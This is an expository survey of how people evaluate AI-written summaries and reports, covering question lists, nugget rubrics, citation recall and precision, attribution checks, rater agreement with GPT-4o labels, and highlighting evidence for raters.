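SummHay's documents average 884 words, so reading 100 of them for each of the 62 examples would have taken about 380 hours. One person could do the comparison because the reference summaries averaged 185 words.

The gap between retrieval and the hierarchical method is too large to dismiss, but there was only one rater, so agreement between raters can't be measured. The rater may also have recognized the methods even with the labels hidden, because hierarchical summaries tended to be more abstract and often left out names and numbers. Summaries in SummHay also have to answer specific queries, which suits a method that begins with a search. On the two other datasets that Pratapa and Mitamura scored automatically, retrieval generally did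 worse than full context.

AI models generated SummHay, so nobody had to read 100 documents to write its references. Each reference lists the insights that its documents contain. These lists are a more reliable answer key than a tired reader would produce, but summarizing such documents may be easier or harder than summarizing real news. Pratapa and Mitamura had human-written references for one of their other datasets, whose examples average 186 news articles, but they didn't use them for the human evaluation.

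They expect that it will be infeasible for people to write good reference summaries for collections of hundreds or thousands of documents, and they recommend developing ways to judge coverage without such references. Synthetic datasets such as SummHay remove the need for people to read all the sources, but they can't supply a reference summary for a real collection.

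## Checking a summary with a fixed list of questions

Instead of writing a reference summary, a person who has read the source collection can write questions about it. Raters then read only the summary and answer the questions, and the share they get right is the summary's score. This score mainly measures coverage. In the example of 30 collections of 50 articles, one question writer per collection would need about 208 hours of reading, a third of the total for three raters who read everything.

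Each additional summary of the same collection needs new raters, though, because someone who has answered a list of questions will remember the answers.

### An example with five questions

Suppose 50 articles cover the closure of a bridge in central London. A system's summary states that the council closed the bridge in May after inspectors found cracks, that bus companies objected, and that the council blamed the contractor. A rater who sees only this summary answers five questions:

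| Question | Correct answer | Rater's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the council close the bridge? | Inspectors found cracks | Inspectors found cracks | 1 |
| When did it close? | March | May | 0 |
| Which two groups objected? | Bus companies and shopkeepers | Bus companies | 0.5 |
| Which river does the bridge cross? | The Thames | The Thames | 1 |
| Who will pay for the repairs? | The government | No answer | 0 |

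The summary scores 2.5 out of 5, or 50%. But it never mentions the river, and the rater answered the question about it from general knowledge. Without that question, the score is 1.5 out of 4, or 37.5%.

The wrong date lowers the score as much as the missing fact about payment, although only the date misleads the reader. Researchers could show the difference by counting wrong and blank answers separately. The score is also still 50% if the system invented the claim about the contractor, because no question covers it.

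A control group can measure the effect of general knowledge. *Discourse Constraints for Document Compression* (Clarke and Lapata, 2010) describes an early study by Morris, Kasper and Adams that used four passages from a business school admissions test, each with eight multiple-choice questions. Some people read the full passage, some read a shortened version, and some saw only the questions. Each question had five options, so guessing alone would earn about 20%. Anything the questions-only group scored above that must have come from general knowledge or hints in the questions.

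### Questions from the source and from a reference summary

Clarke and Lapata tested programs that shorten a document by deleting words from its sentences. Two people independently read each document and drafted up to ten factual questions with answers. They compared and revised their drafts until they agreed on one list. The researchers dropped documents with too few agreed questions or with ambiguous ones. Six of the 31 test documents remained, with five to eight questions each. These six may have been unusually straightforward, since two readers could agree on what to ask.

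A total of 116 unpaid volunteers answered the questions on a website, and nobody saw two versions of the same document. The site locked each answer once the volunteer had confirmed it, because a later question could reveal an earlier answer. Volunteers answered 85% of the questions correctly from versions shortened by people, 71% from the best program's versions, and 51% and 52% from the other two programs' versions. The questions revealed a difference between the three programs, although their readability ratings didn't differ significantly.

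Later researchers took their questions from a reference summary. For *Ranking Sentences for Extractive Summarization with Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Narayan, Cohen and Lapata wrote 71 questions, two to six per reference summary, without looking at the articles. They wrote 100 questions for 50 news articles in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (2018), where the reference summaries averaged 23 words. A follow-up, *What is this Article about?* (2019), added 61 questions for a second news dataset. In all three studies, five raters answered the questions for each summary.

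Once a reference summary exists, writing the questions from it takes little work, because the question writer doesn't have to read the sources. But the questions then cover only what the reference's writer thought worth including, so this method has most of the weaknesses of comparing summaries with a single reference.

The 2018 studies also changed the scoring slightly. Clarke and Lapata gave half a point for each correct part when a question required two answers. The later studies cite that method but gave half a point for any partially correct answer, which is harder to apply consistently. For example, one of their questions asks what post a man resigned from, and the answer is "Sunderland boss". Two scorers could disagree about whether "football manager" deserves half a point.

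In the study of 50 articles, Narayan and colleagues also had raters read each article and compare two summaries of it. The preference score in the table is the share of times raters chose a system's summary as better, minus the share of times they chose it as worse.

| Summaries by | Questions answered correctly | Preference score |
|---|---|---|
| The reference's author | 97% | 0.431 |
| T-ConvS2S (the researchers' own system) | 46% | 0.037 |
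| ConvS2S | 31% | −0.130 |
| PtGen | 21% | −0.218 |
| One sentence copied from the article | 16% | −0.121 |

The references score 97% because the questions came from them. The missing 3% is presumably due to raters' mistakes and strict scoring, so a perfect summary would probably lose roughly as many points.

Each copied sentence is the one in its article that shares the most wording with the reference summary. These sentences came last on the questions but third on preference, although the differences in preference among the bottom three weren't statistically significant. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith would be the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. The copied sentence names the Liberal Democrat, Green and UKIP candidates instead, so a rater can't use it to answer who will stand for the Conservatives.

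### Nuggets and rubrics

A nugget is a fact that a good answer to a given request should contain, and a rubric is a list of criteria that a rater checks one by one. Nuggets and rubrics work much like a list of questions, except that the rater sees the expected fact and decides whether the text contains it. Raters therefore can't answer a question from general knowledge and credit the summary for it. But a rater who knows the expected answer may read it into a vague sentence from which another reader would have learned nothing.

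The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations run by NIST, has applied this approach to systems that search for documents and write an answer from them. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) describes TREC's 2024 track on such systems as focused on detecting nuggets.

Some nuggets matter more than others, so the author of a list can mark each one as vital or optional and give optional nuggets a lower weight, w:

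score = (vital nuggets found + w × optional nuggets found) ÷ (all vital nuggets + w × all optional nuggets)

Suppose a list has four vital nuggets and six optional ones. Report A contains all four vital nuggets and nothing else. Report B contains two vital nuggets and all six optional ones.

| Weight of an optional nugget | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 71% |
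| 0 | 100% | 50% |

Report A wins only if optional nuggets have a weight below one third. At half weight, a report that omits half of the nuggets the author called vital still scores higher with this list. Publishing the score for vital nuggets separately therefore helps.

The Pyramid method weights each point by how many people included it, whereas with a fixed list of questions, one person or one AI model may decide how much each point counts. Hwang and colleagues studied a benchmark of computer science questions in which a model writes the whole rubric by extracting important points from several systems' reports and merging them. For 25 questions, five experts ranked these rubrics against two other kinds by coverage, comprehensiveness and how useful they would be for judging reports. The rubrics drawn from reports won 70% of their comparisons, those a model wrote from its own knowledge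 won 40%, and those written by people won 28%.

This is evidence that a list written by a person isn't automatically better, but the experts may just have preferred longer lists. Extracting points from reports can also leave out important evidence. If every system's search missed the largest trial of a treatment, no report will mention that trial, so it won't be on the list.

A person checking a model's draft can quickly delete trivial or repeated items. Finding what the draft lacks takes much longer because the checker has to know the sources, so a quick check mostly improves the items already there.

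Hwang and colleagues also asked experts how fully each report covered what they had expected to see, and compared their answers with the scores from the model-written rubrics for pairs of reports. When the questions were close to the experts' fields, the two methods agreed on which report was better, or that neither was, for 58% of pairs. When the experts had written the questions about their own research, agreement was 60%, but the rank correlation fell from 0.49 to 0.21. This is weak evidence, since there were only 60 and 75 pairs, but it fits the idea that a model's list is closer to what a reasonably informed reader would expect than to what a specialist would.

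Lists written by models can also be far too long for people to check. In *DRBench Pro*, where two raters agreed closely on whether reports contained given points, Huang and colleagues had a model write 44,102 points for 144 research tasks, or about 306 per task. Each point comes from a link between two Wikipedia articles, and a report gets no credit for covering a point only partially. Testing 16 systems on every task requires about 706,000 verdicts, which would take one person nearly 5,900 hours at 30 seconds each, so an AI judge did the scoring. People labelled only about 0.5% as many points as the judge did, and the judge's macro-F1 against their labels was 0.893, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

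### LCFO and questions about longer documents

In *LCFO*, Costa-jussà, Andrews and colleagues (2024) collected 252 documents averaging 4,814 words, including court opinions, government reports and television scripts. Writers read each document in full and wrote three summaries of it, at about 20%, 10% and 5% of its length. They also wrote 13 to 15 questions with answers, and recorded which paragraph of the document and which summaries contained each answer.

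The instructions called for open questions, preferably about reasons, that a reader couldn't answer from general knowledge. Writers also had to use information from the middle of each section, which should discourage them from reading only the openings and endings.

A published example uses three summaries of a government report on electronic payments. A reader can answer all 15 questions from the longest summary, 12 from the middle one and six from the shortest. According to the instructions, the answers should cover points in the summary, so the longest summary's perfect score isn't informative. Even the shortest was supposed to keep all the core ideas, so its score of 40% means that either the writer dropped some of them or most of the questions were about details.

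The example also shows how hard it is to follow the rule about general knowledge. One question asks how financial education could help people use electronic payments safely. The answer is that it could teach them to use new payment systems safely, avoid financial harm and get help when something goes wrong. Most people could say roughly that without reading anything. Giving the questions to a few people who haven't seen the summaries would be an easy way to find questions like this.

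Costa-jussà and colleagues had raters judge whether a summary answered each question, rather than answer the questions themselves. Raters marked yes if the summary stated, heavily implied or logically entailed the answer, and no otherwise. But they had already read the source document to score the summaries on other qualities, so some may have remembered an answer from the document and credited the summary with it.

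This procedure also lost the time usually saved by reading only the summaries. Three raters judged each of about 1,000 sets of summaries, so reading the documents would have taken about 1,000 hours at 240 words a minute. Reading only the summaries would have taken about 350 hours if they were all the intended length.

Costa-jussà and colleagues published no scores from the questions, and their overall ratings are hard to interpret without them. On a ten-point scale, the longest summaries averaged 7.78 when written by people and 7.52 when written by the AI model GPT-4o-mini. For the shortest summaries, the averages were 6.61 for people and 7.25 for the model. The question scores might have shown whether the human writers lost more content than the model as they shortened their summaries, although questions based on the human writers' summaries would have favoured them.

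### How much the choice of questions matters

The electronic payments example illustrates how much a score can depend on the list. If the list had only five of the 15 questions, someone could deliberately choose five that the shortest summary answers, for a score of 100%, or five that it doesn't, for a score of 0%. If the five were chosen at random, the summary would score 20% or less about 29% of the time, and 60% or more about 29% of the time.

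Hiring more raters doesn't reduce this variation, because they all answer the same questions. Using more questions and documents reduces only the random part of it. If one person writes every list and cares more about dates than causes, summaries full of dates will score well no matter how many lists there are.

Researchers could measure the effect directly by having two people write separate lists for the same sources and scoring the same summaries with both. Clarke and Lapata had two independent drafts for each document but merged them before testing anything. Hwang and colleagues had three kinds of rubric for the same questions and asked experts which they preferred. Scoring the reports with all three would have shown whether the choice of rubric changes which system ranks first.

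Huang and colleagues found that the ranking of systems stayed stable when they varied the settings of their scoring formula, but they used the same list of points each time. Their results also show that the ranking can depend on what is being scored. Perplexity Sonar Deep Research scored higher than one version of Qwen3.8 Max (54% to 50%) on how far reports followed chains of related facts, but lower (40% to 47%) on how many different directions they covered.

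The closest evidence comes from Harman and Over, who found that scores differed greatly when they changed the reference summary. Questions written from two different references would probably also produce very different scores.

### Published lists

A published list lets other researchers check the questions and compare new systems with old ones. *Jointly Extracting and Compressing Documents with Summary State Representations* (2019), for example, tested a new system on the 20 articles and the questions that Narayan and colleagues had released the year before.

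But a developer who has the questions can write a system to answer them. The LCFO instructions ask for answers of at least 30 words, so 15 answers need about 450 words, and a summary at 10% of the average document's length has about 480. A text that listed the answers would fit and score 100%, even if it was useless as a summary. Developers who aren't trying to cheat will also gradually fit a system to the questions, though to a lesser degree, if they try several versions and keep whichever scores best on the same 71 questions.

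Huang and colleagues give the systems only the research request and keep the list hidden. This prevents a system from copying the answers during the test, but it also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the list. As a compromise, the writer can draft twice as many questions as necessary while the sources are still fresh in memory, which requires no extra reading, then publish half and keep the rest for later tests.

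### False statements that no question covers

A question can expose a false statement if it concerns the same fact. When the manager Dick Advocaat resigned from Sunderland football club, ConvS2S wrote that the club had sacked him. Narayan and colleagues asked who had resigned, and they point out that this summary doesn't answer the question even though it names him. But this check works only if raters are strict. Advocaat is the only person in the summary, so a rater who wants to give an answer will probably name him and get full marks.

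Other errors from the same study would probably not lower a summary's score. In one T-ConvS2S summary, Advocaat had resigned "until the end of the season", which makes no sense. The two questions were who had resigned and from what post, and a rater could answer both from the summary. In another article, church leaders had asked a residents' group to call off a protest in North Belfast, but in the T-ConvS2S summary the protest had taken place. One question was where the protest was supposed to happen, and a rater could still correctly answer North Belfast.

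Clarke and Lapata found a worse distortion in their own outputs. In one news story, an attacker told his victim not to report the crime. After a program deleted some words, he seemed to have urged her to report it. A question about what he told her would have revealed the mistake, but nobody can write a question for every sentence whose meaning a program might reverse.

Longer lists help only a little in finding invented statements, because the questions come from the sources and an invented statement can be about anything. To find these statements, raters have to look for evidence for each claim in the summary.

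## Checking each claim against the passage it cites

With a citation, a rater knows where to look for evidence, so checking a claim can take seconds even when the sources total 100,000 words. Researchers use "attribution" for the relation between a claim and a cited passage that supports it.

### The "according to" test

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, set out a protocol called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). It has two yes-or-no questions:

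1. Can you understand all the information in the text? The rater sees the text and any earlier conversation, but not the source.
2. Does the source support all of it? Raters who answered yes to question 1 now see the source, and ask themselves whether they could accurately put "according to the source" in front of the text.

Hiding the source makes raters stricter about unclear wording. If a summary contains "he resigned in May" but never names him, a rater with the article open will fill in the name without noticing that other readers can't.

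Question 2 is also strict. Raters answer no if even one detail is unsupported, the wording is misleading, or context is missing. But they may combine passages and do simple arithmetic. For example, a passage that gives George Harrison's birth date as February 1943 and the release date of his album *Wonderwall Music* as November 1968 supports the claim that he was 25 when it came out.

Rashkin and colleagues trained nine full-time raters and had five of them judge each item. For news summaries, the raters compared the whole summary with the whole article, because two statements can each be accurate but mislead together. The agreement figures below therefore don't come from checks of short cited passages. Two of the researchers served as the experts and agreed on answers for 50 summaries.

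| Question about a news summary | Agreement between raters | Krippendorff's alpha | Agreement with experts | Alpha with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can you understand it? | 80% | 0.46 | 60% | −0.04 |
| Does the article support all of it? | 89% | 0.69 | 86% | 0.61 |

Surprisingly, raters agreed less on the question that looks easier. Many of the summaries were vague in the way news highlights are. In one, a university lecturer "shares his expert advice". The raters accepted this summary but the experts didn't, presumably because it leaves out what the advice is about. On the support question, alpha was slightly higher for the three other kinds of text in the study, at 0.74 to 0.79.

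By the end of the study, rating a news summary still took 264 seconds on average, compared with 73 seconds for an answer in a conversation. Rashkin and colleagues think this is mainly because the news articles were much longer than the other sources.

A program can easily score well on this test by copying sentences from the article. Among summaries that raters could understand, 99% of those from one such program passed, compared with 54% of the highlights that journalists had written.

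### Citation recall and citation precision

AIS gives one verdict on one piece of text. To score a response that has many citations, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures:

citation recall = claims that their citations fully support ÷ all claims about the world

citation precision = citations that support their claim ÷ all citations

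Each sentence counts as one claim. Recall falls when a system leaves claims uncited or cites the wrong pages for them. Precision falls when it adds citations that don't help support the claim. A system that cited every web page for every sentence would have high recall but very low precision.

Some citations support only part of a claim. They count towards precision only if the claim's citations together support all of it and none of them does so alone. Suppose a summary has ten claims and twelve citations:

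| Claims | Citations | What the rater finds | Claims with full support | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 5 | Each citation supports all of its claim | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 2 | Each supports a different half | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | 2 | One supports all of it, the other only half | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 2 | Both support the same half | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | The citation is irrelevant | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | There is no citation | 0 | 0 |
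| Total | 12 | | 7 | 8 |

Recall is 7 ÷ 10 = 70% and precision is 8 ÷ 12 = 67%. Liu and colleagues also combine them into a single score, F1, which is 2 × 0.70 × 0.67 ÷ (0.70 + 0.67) = 0.68.

The treatment of partial support makes a large difference. With exactly the same verdicts, precision in this example could be anything from 50% to 92%:

| Rule for a citation that supports part of a claim | Citation precision |
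|---|---|
| It never counts | 50% |
| It counts if it is needed to complete the claim | 67% |
| It counts as half | 71% |
| It always counts | 92% |

Researchers use different rules for what counts as support. *InsightRAG* (2026), a study of AI-written literature surveys, used an AI judge and counted partial support as support. *Actions with Receipts* (2026), a study of how to audit AI agents, accepts a claim only if at least one of its citations fully supports it on its own. Claim 6 would fail that test, and recall in the example would drop to 60%.

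Terms such as citation recall can also change meaning between papers. *TRACSUM* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares a system's citations with a reference list of sentences from each medical abstract. It defines citation recall as the share of the listed sentences that the system also cited, provided that each one supports the summary by itself. A system that cited an equally good sentence from elsewhere in the abstract would get no credit for it.

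### Four search engines in 2023

Liu and colleagues used their measures to audit four products that searched the web to answer questions. They asked each one 1,450 questions in February and March 2023, including old Google searches, requests for explanations on Reddit and essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. The 34 raters, all from Amazon Mechanical Turk, had passed a qualification test, and they took about four minutes to judge a response with citations. One rater judged each response. On a sample of 250 that three raters judged, pairs of raters agreed at least 82% of the time.

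| Product | Citation recall | Citation precision | Usefulness, as rated (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

Recall averaged 51.5% and precision 74.5%. These figures are out of date, since they describe the first months of a new kind of product. A more lasting finding is that the products with less accurate citations were rated more useful, with a correlation of −0.96, although four products are very few for a correlation.

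Liu and colleagues suspect that copying explains why an unhelpful answer can have accurate citations. One exam question was whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society. Bing Chat copied sentences about biological evolution from the pages it cited, so its citations were accurate but its answer was mostly irrelevant.

### Judging from scratch or correcting a model's label

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) covers a track for systems that retrieve documents and write answers from them. NIST's raters also judged whether the cited passages supported the answers, in 45 submissions on 36 topics. Systems could cite up to 20 passages for a sentence, and judging all of them would have cost too much. The organizers chose to cover more topics, so raters judged only the first passage cited for each sentence. Full support scored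 1, partial support 0.5 and no support 0. Claim 6 in the example above would score 0.5 because raters would see only its first citation, although its two citations together support all of it.

For 22 topics, raters judged 6,742 pairs of a sentence and a passage from scratch. For the other 14 topics, they judged 4,165 pairs after seeing the label that the AI model GPT-4o had given each one.

| Label | From scratch: raters | From scratch: GPT-4o | With GPT-4o's label shown: raters | With label shown: GPT-4o |
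|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full support | 41% | 46% | 44% | 49% |
| Partial support | 25% | 36% | 26% | 32% |
| No support | 35% | 18% | 31% | 19% |

The raters' labels matched GPT-4o's 56% of the time when the raters worked from scratch and 72% of the time when they saw its label. Correcting for chance agreement, using the percentages in the table, gives a Cohen's kappa of about 0.33 in the first case and about 0.57 in the second.

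The label may have stopped raters from making careless mistakes, or raters may have deferred to it. The study can't separate these explanations, and the two groups of topics may also have differed in difficulty. A better test would assign the same pairs at random to both conditions and include some pairs that the researchers know the model labeled wrongly. Raters who use the label only to catch their own mistakes would still reject the wrong labels.

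Some evidence suggests that the raters made mistakes. Another person judged 537 of the pairs on which the rater and GPT-4o had disagreed. This person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original rater 31% of the time for topics judged from scratch, and 52% and 37% of the time for the other topics. However, this was only one person's opinion, and checking only disagreements can't reveal mistakes that the rater and the model shared.

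Thakur and colleagues found that raters sometimes missed evidence in the middle or at the end of a passage, even though most passages were only 500 to 1,000 characters long. In one case, an answer said that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, and the rater chose "no support" even though the passage gave both ages. Other raters accepted claims that the passage didn't contain, perhaps because they already knew they were true. GPT-4o made different mistakes. It sometimes overlooked the end of a sentence, and it gave partial credit to passages that were only on the same theme.

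The disagreements mattered less for ranking the systems. Rankings from human and GPT-4o labels had a Kendall correlation of at least 0.79, so at most about 10% of system pairs changed order.

### Raters who see only the cited text

In *Attributable by Construction*, Guan (2026) tested how the length of the cited text affects checking by comparing three ways of summarizing sets of news articles. The first was an ordinary AI model that cited whole passages. The second, Attribute First, selects short pieces of source text and then writes from them. The third, Guan's own system CAMS, breaks the articles into claims, ties each to an exact quotation, and groups matching claims from different articles before writing.

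Three graduate students each judged the same 765 claims, 255 from each of three systems, for a total of 2,295 judgments. Cited text is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| System | Cited text per claim | Claims judged fully supported | Average time per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model citing passages | 95 tokens | 68% | 31 seconds |
| Attribute First | 34 tokens | 82% | 14 seconds |
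| CAMS | 22 tokens | 89% | 9 seconds |

The design is careful for a study whose author had built one of the systems. The raters weren't told which system had produced a claim, saw the three systems' claims in a mixed order, and were paid by the hour, so they had no reason to rush. Fleiss' kappa was 0.68. However, much of the time saved is reading time. If a token is about three-quarters of a word, then at 240 words a minute, 95 tokens take 18 seconds to read and 22 tokens take four. That accounts for roughly 14 of the 22 seconds between the slowest and fastest systems. Guan also acknowledges that the study can't separate the benefit of organizing a summary around claims from the benefit of shorter citations.

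The raters saw only the claim and its cited text, not the rest of the article. They had no "cannot tell" option and had to answer "not supported" when the text was insufficient. So some of the 11% of CAMS claims that failed may have been supported elsewhere in the same articles. The numbers measure how well each system cited its claims and set a lower limit on how many were faithful.

This default suits a reader who wants to know whether a citation is good enough to rely on, but it puts false claims in the same category as true claims with poor citations. *Actions with Receipts* uses the same default and adds a separate tag for cases that the cited text can't settle, so researchers can count them later. Guan's raters could also have gone back to the articles for the roughly 155 of 765 claims that failed, since the article sets averaged only 1,200 words, or five minutes of reading.

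Short quotations can produce even higher agreement. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), two people and an AI judge labelled 70 medical claims, each with a quotation meant to support it. Cohen's kappa was between 0.81 and 0.86 for every pair of raters. But the researchers chose the claims to include 30 that the AI judge had called fully supported and 30 it had called partially supported. Such an even mix tends to raise kappa, and the mix in ordinary summaries is probably much less even.

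### What a correct citation leaves open

Neither citation recall nor citation precision measures coverage. A summary of fifty articles could be one trivial sentence with one accurate citation and still score 100% on both.

The cited source may also give only one side of a dispute. In Guan's example of a drug recall, the model that cited passages linked an impurity in the drug to an outside supplier and cited an article containing the company's explanation. According to another article in the set, government investigators had traced the contamination to the company's own plant in Ohio. The summary left this out, and a rater who saw only the cited passage would have had no reason to suspect it.

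This seems to be common. On DiverseSumm, the dataset of news stories covered by several outlets, two people checked whether summaries presented both sides when articles contradicted each other. The model citing passages did so for 18% of the conflicts and Attribute First for 22%. Even the best system, CAMS, did so for only 61%.

A source can also be out of date. Suppose a report recommends an air filter for hospital wards and cites a 2015 guideline that a new edition reversed in 2025. The citation is accurate, and the sentence would be true if it began "according to the 2015 guideline". By design, AIS leaves source quality to other methods, and Liu and colleagues likewise warn that a verifiable claim isn't necessarily true. Showing raters the date of each source would help them ask whether it is still current, but they would still have to find the new edition.

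Other claims have no citation. Writers don't usually repeat a citation after every sentence, so a missing one doesn't always mean missing evidence. Han and colleagues give the example of a report that cites a source for the efficiency of a new solar cell and explains the improvement in the next sentence without citing anything. Their automatic checker looks for earlier sentences that the uncited one depends on and checks the uncited sentence against the sources they cite. In the example, this finds the evidence for the explanation but none for a later claim that the panels can survive a Category 4 hurricane.

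Conclusions are harder to check against a cited passage. "The filters are therefore worth the cost" might depend on every citation in the report, but none of the cited sources contains it, so a rater has to judge whether the reasoning holds. Raters who check only the claims that have citations will skip this sentence, even though it may be the one the hospital manager acts on.

### "Most of the ten trials"

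Suppose the report claims that most of the ten trials of the filter found fewer infections. Six did, three found no clear difference and one found more infections. The report cites three of the six, and all three citations are accurate.

Suppose a report makes a claim about the results of ten trials and cites three of them. A rater who opens the three cited passages sees that each reports fewer infections. But they show only that at least three of the ten trials had this result, and the report could have cited the same three even if the other seven had found the opposite. Under Liu and colleagues' rules, the claim doesn't have full support and none of the three citations counts towards precision. A less strict rater could easily accept the claim because all three passages report fewer infections.

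A rater needs to find six trials with fewer infections to confirm the claim, or five without to reject it. If the rater reads the trials in random order, they will need to read an average of 6 × 11 ÷ (k + 1) trials for a true claim, where k is the number of trials with fewer infections, and 5 × 11 ÷ (m + 1) for a false claim, where m is the number without.

| Trials with fewer infections | Is the claim true? | Trials to read, on average |
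|---|---|---|
| 10 | Yes | 6.0 |
| 8 | Yes | 7.3 |
| 6 | Yes | 9.4 |
| 5 | No | 9.2 |
| 3 | No | 6.9 |

One good citation saves the rater nearly all of the reading needed to check an ordinary claim, but no single citation can do that for a claim about what most of the sources say. When the majority is narrow, confirming such a claim takes nearly as much reading as rejecting it.

AIS can handle such a claim in principle, because it lets raters combine several passages and do arithmetic. One of its examples adds up the running times of three films. The report would have to cite all ten trials, preferably in a table with one row per trial. The rater could then check ten simple claims and count the results. At the 31 seconds per passage in Guan's study, this would take about five minutes.

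The rater also needs a rule for what counts as a reduction. If two of the six reductions were small enough to be due to chance, only four trials found a statistically significant reduction, and the claim is false by that standard. Without such a rule, two careful raters could read the same passages and disagree about the claim.

The claim is even harder to check without "of the ten", because "Most trials found fewer infections" is about every trial that exists. If the search missed three trials that found no reduction, the true count is six out of 13, and checking the citations won't reveal that.

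Current systems don't reliably find every relevant source, even in easier cases. In Guan's test of 450 facts that two or more articles supported, CAMS found 64% of the supporting sources and Attribute First found 38%. Missing one source does little harm when each article states the fact by itself, but it can change whether a claim about a majority appears to be supported.

### Do readers prefer more citations?

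Few readers will do this much checking. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied which answers people prefer when nobody asks them to check anything. Visitors to a website put questions to two anonymous AI models with web search and could vote for the better answer. The site collected more than 12,000 votes on 13 models between March and May 2025.

The researchers estimated how features of the answers relate to the votes with a model of this form:

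log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = difference in the strength of the two models + β × difference in the feature

Here p is the probability that a user prefers the first answer, and the difference in the feature is standardized. For the number of citations, β was 0.209, so between two equally strong models, the answer with more citations would get about 55% of the votes if the difference were one unit.

For about 800 conversations, an AI model also checked whether each cited page supported its claim, was irrelevant to it or contradicted it. β was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, so a response with one extra unit of either would win about 57% of the votes. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect on the votes.

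The study found only a correlation, which has several possible explanations. Users may not have opened the links. They also preferred longer answers (β = 0.334), and an answer that makes more claims has room for more citations of every kind. Some pages that the AI model marked as irrelevant may also have interested users for other reasons.

The 2023 audit also suggests that raters don't simply prefer answers with citations. YouChat often gave none, yet raters found its answers the most useful of the four systems'. Perhaps people have come to expect citations since then, or YouChat's answers were better in other ways.

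An experiment could settle much of this by showing people the same answer with its correct citations, with the citations shuffled so that they no longer match the claims, or with no citations. If people like the correct and shuffled versions equally, and prefer both to the version without citations, then they are responding to the presence of citations and not to whether the citations support the claims. Until someone runs this experiment, researchers should be cautious about using overall preference to compare systems that cite different numbers of sources.

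## Showing raters selected passages

A rater who checks citations sees only evidence that the summarizer chose. Researchers can instead choose for themselves what raters read, in three main ways:

- Highlights: people read the sources in advance and mark what they consider important. Raters can then judge whether a summary covers the marked points.
- Retrieved passages: a program searches the sources for the sentences most closely related to each claim. Raters can confirm a claim if one of those sentences supports it. If none does, the program may just have missed the right one.
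- Random samples: raters read a few whole documents drawn at random. They can estimate how common a fact or opinion is in the collection, but they will often miss one that appears in only a few documents.

### Highlights on short news articles

*HighRES* (Hardy, Narayan and Vlachos, 2019) tested highlights on 50 BBC news articles. Ten crowd workers read each article and highlighted up to 30 words, slightly more than in a typical one-sentence summary from this dataset. They also answered a true-or-false question about the article, and the researchers discarded the highlights of anyone who got it wrong.

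The workers disagreed a lot about what was important. Together, the ten marked 38% of the average article, and Fleiss' kappa for whether a word deserved highlighting was only 0.19. Hardy and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences of opinion. Their method uses these differences by showing raters the whole article with the most frequently marked words in the darkest color, much as the Pyramid method gives more weight to points that several people included.

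Three raters scored each summary from 1 to 100 on whether it contained all the important information and whether it contained only important information. The researchers also collected scores from raters who saw the article without highlights.

| Summaries by | All important information: with highlights | Without | Only important information: with highlights | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The article's journalist | 56.8 | 52.5 | 67.9 | 66.0 |
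| T-ConvS2S | 50.0 | 41.0 | 57.4 | 52.6 |
| PtGen | 44.4 | 39.2 | 50.9 | 48.6 |

The order was the same with or without highlights, but highlights widened the gap between the two systems. Hardy and colleagues conclude that highlights bring out differences that other methods would hide. They also report that highlights improved agreement, but the evidence for this is weak. They measured agreement by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the scores divided by their average. For T-ConvS2S, the coefficient fell from 0.83 to 0.80 on the first question. But highlights also raised every average, which lowers the coefficient even if raters disagree as much as before.

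Multiplying each coefficient of variation by its average gives a rough standard deviation. The standard deviations were larger with highlights in five of the six comparisons, and nearly all were above 30 points. With only 150 scores per system, the wider gap between the systems could easily be due to chance.

Neither question is about whether the summary is true, so the method measures coverage. Its main advantage over a single reference summary is that it draws on ten people's opinions. For one article about a weather warning in Scotland, both systems' summaries contained words that the workers had highlighted but the reference summary lacked.

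Highlights could greatly shorten the reading for large collections. If ten people each marked 250 words in the 50-article example, they would mark at most 2,500 of the 100,000 words, which a rater could read in about ten minutes. But those ten people would first need a total of about 69 hours to read the articles, so the highlights would save time only if researchers reused them for many summaries. Hardy and colleagues always gave their raters the full article, so they didn't test whether raters can judge summaries from the highlights alone.

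### Hints for checking long stories

Krishna and colleagues tested whether highlighting the evidence for each claim helps raters find errors. They used science fiction stories roughly 12 times as long as the BBC articles.

To choose a program for finding the evidence, they took 125 claims from human-written summaries and marked the sentences in the story that best supported each one. They then measured how often each of eight programs ranked a marked sentence among its top results. Three of the eight are shown here:

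| Program | In the top 3 | In the top 5 | In the top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperPAL, which links summaries to their sources | 61% | 68% | 77% |
| MultiVers, a fact-checker | 47% | 58% | 71% |
| BM25, a keyword search | 38% | 46% | 56% |

SuperPAL was the best of the eight. For the main experiment, the researchers altered 50 claims by swapping a name or other detail or adding a negation, and edited the surrounding text so the summary didn't contradict itself. Raters judged these and 50 unaltered claims with no hints, with up to five sentences highlighted by SuperPAL, or with sentences the researchers had picked by hand.

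| Hints | Accuracy | Fleiss' kappa | Median time per claim | Median time, first five claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 0.71 | 41.4 seconds | 115.6 seconds |
| SuperPAL | 92% | 0.64 | 48.2 seconds | 84.6 seconds |
| Picked by hand | 92% | 0.63 | 40.4 seconds | 60.4 seconds |

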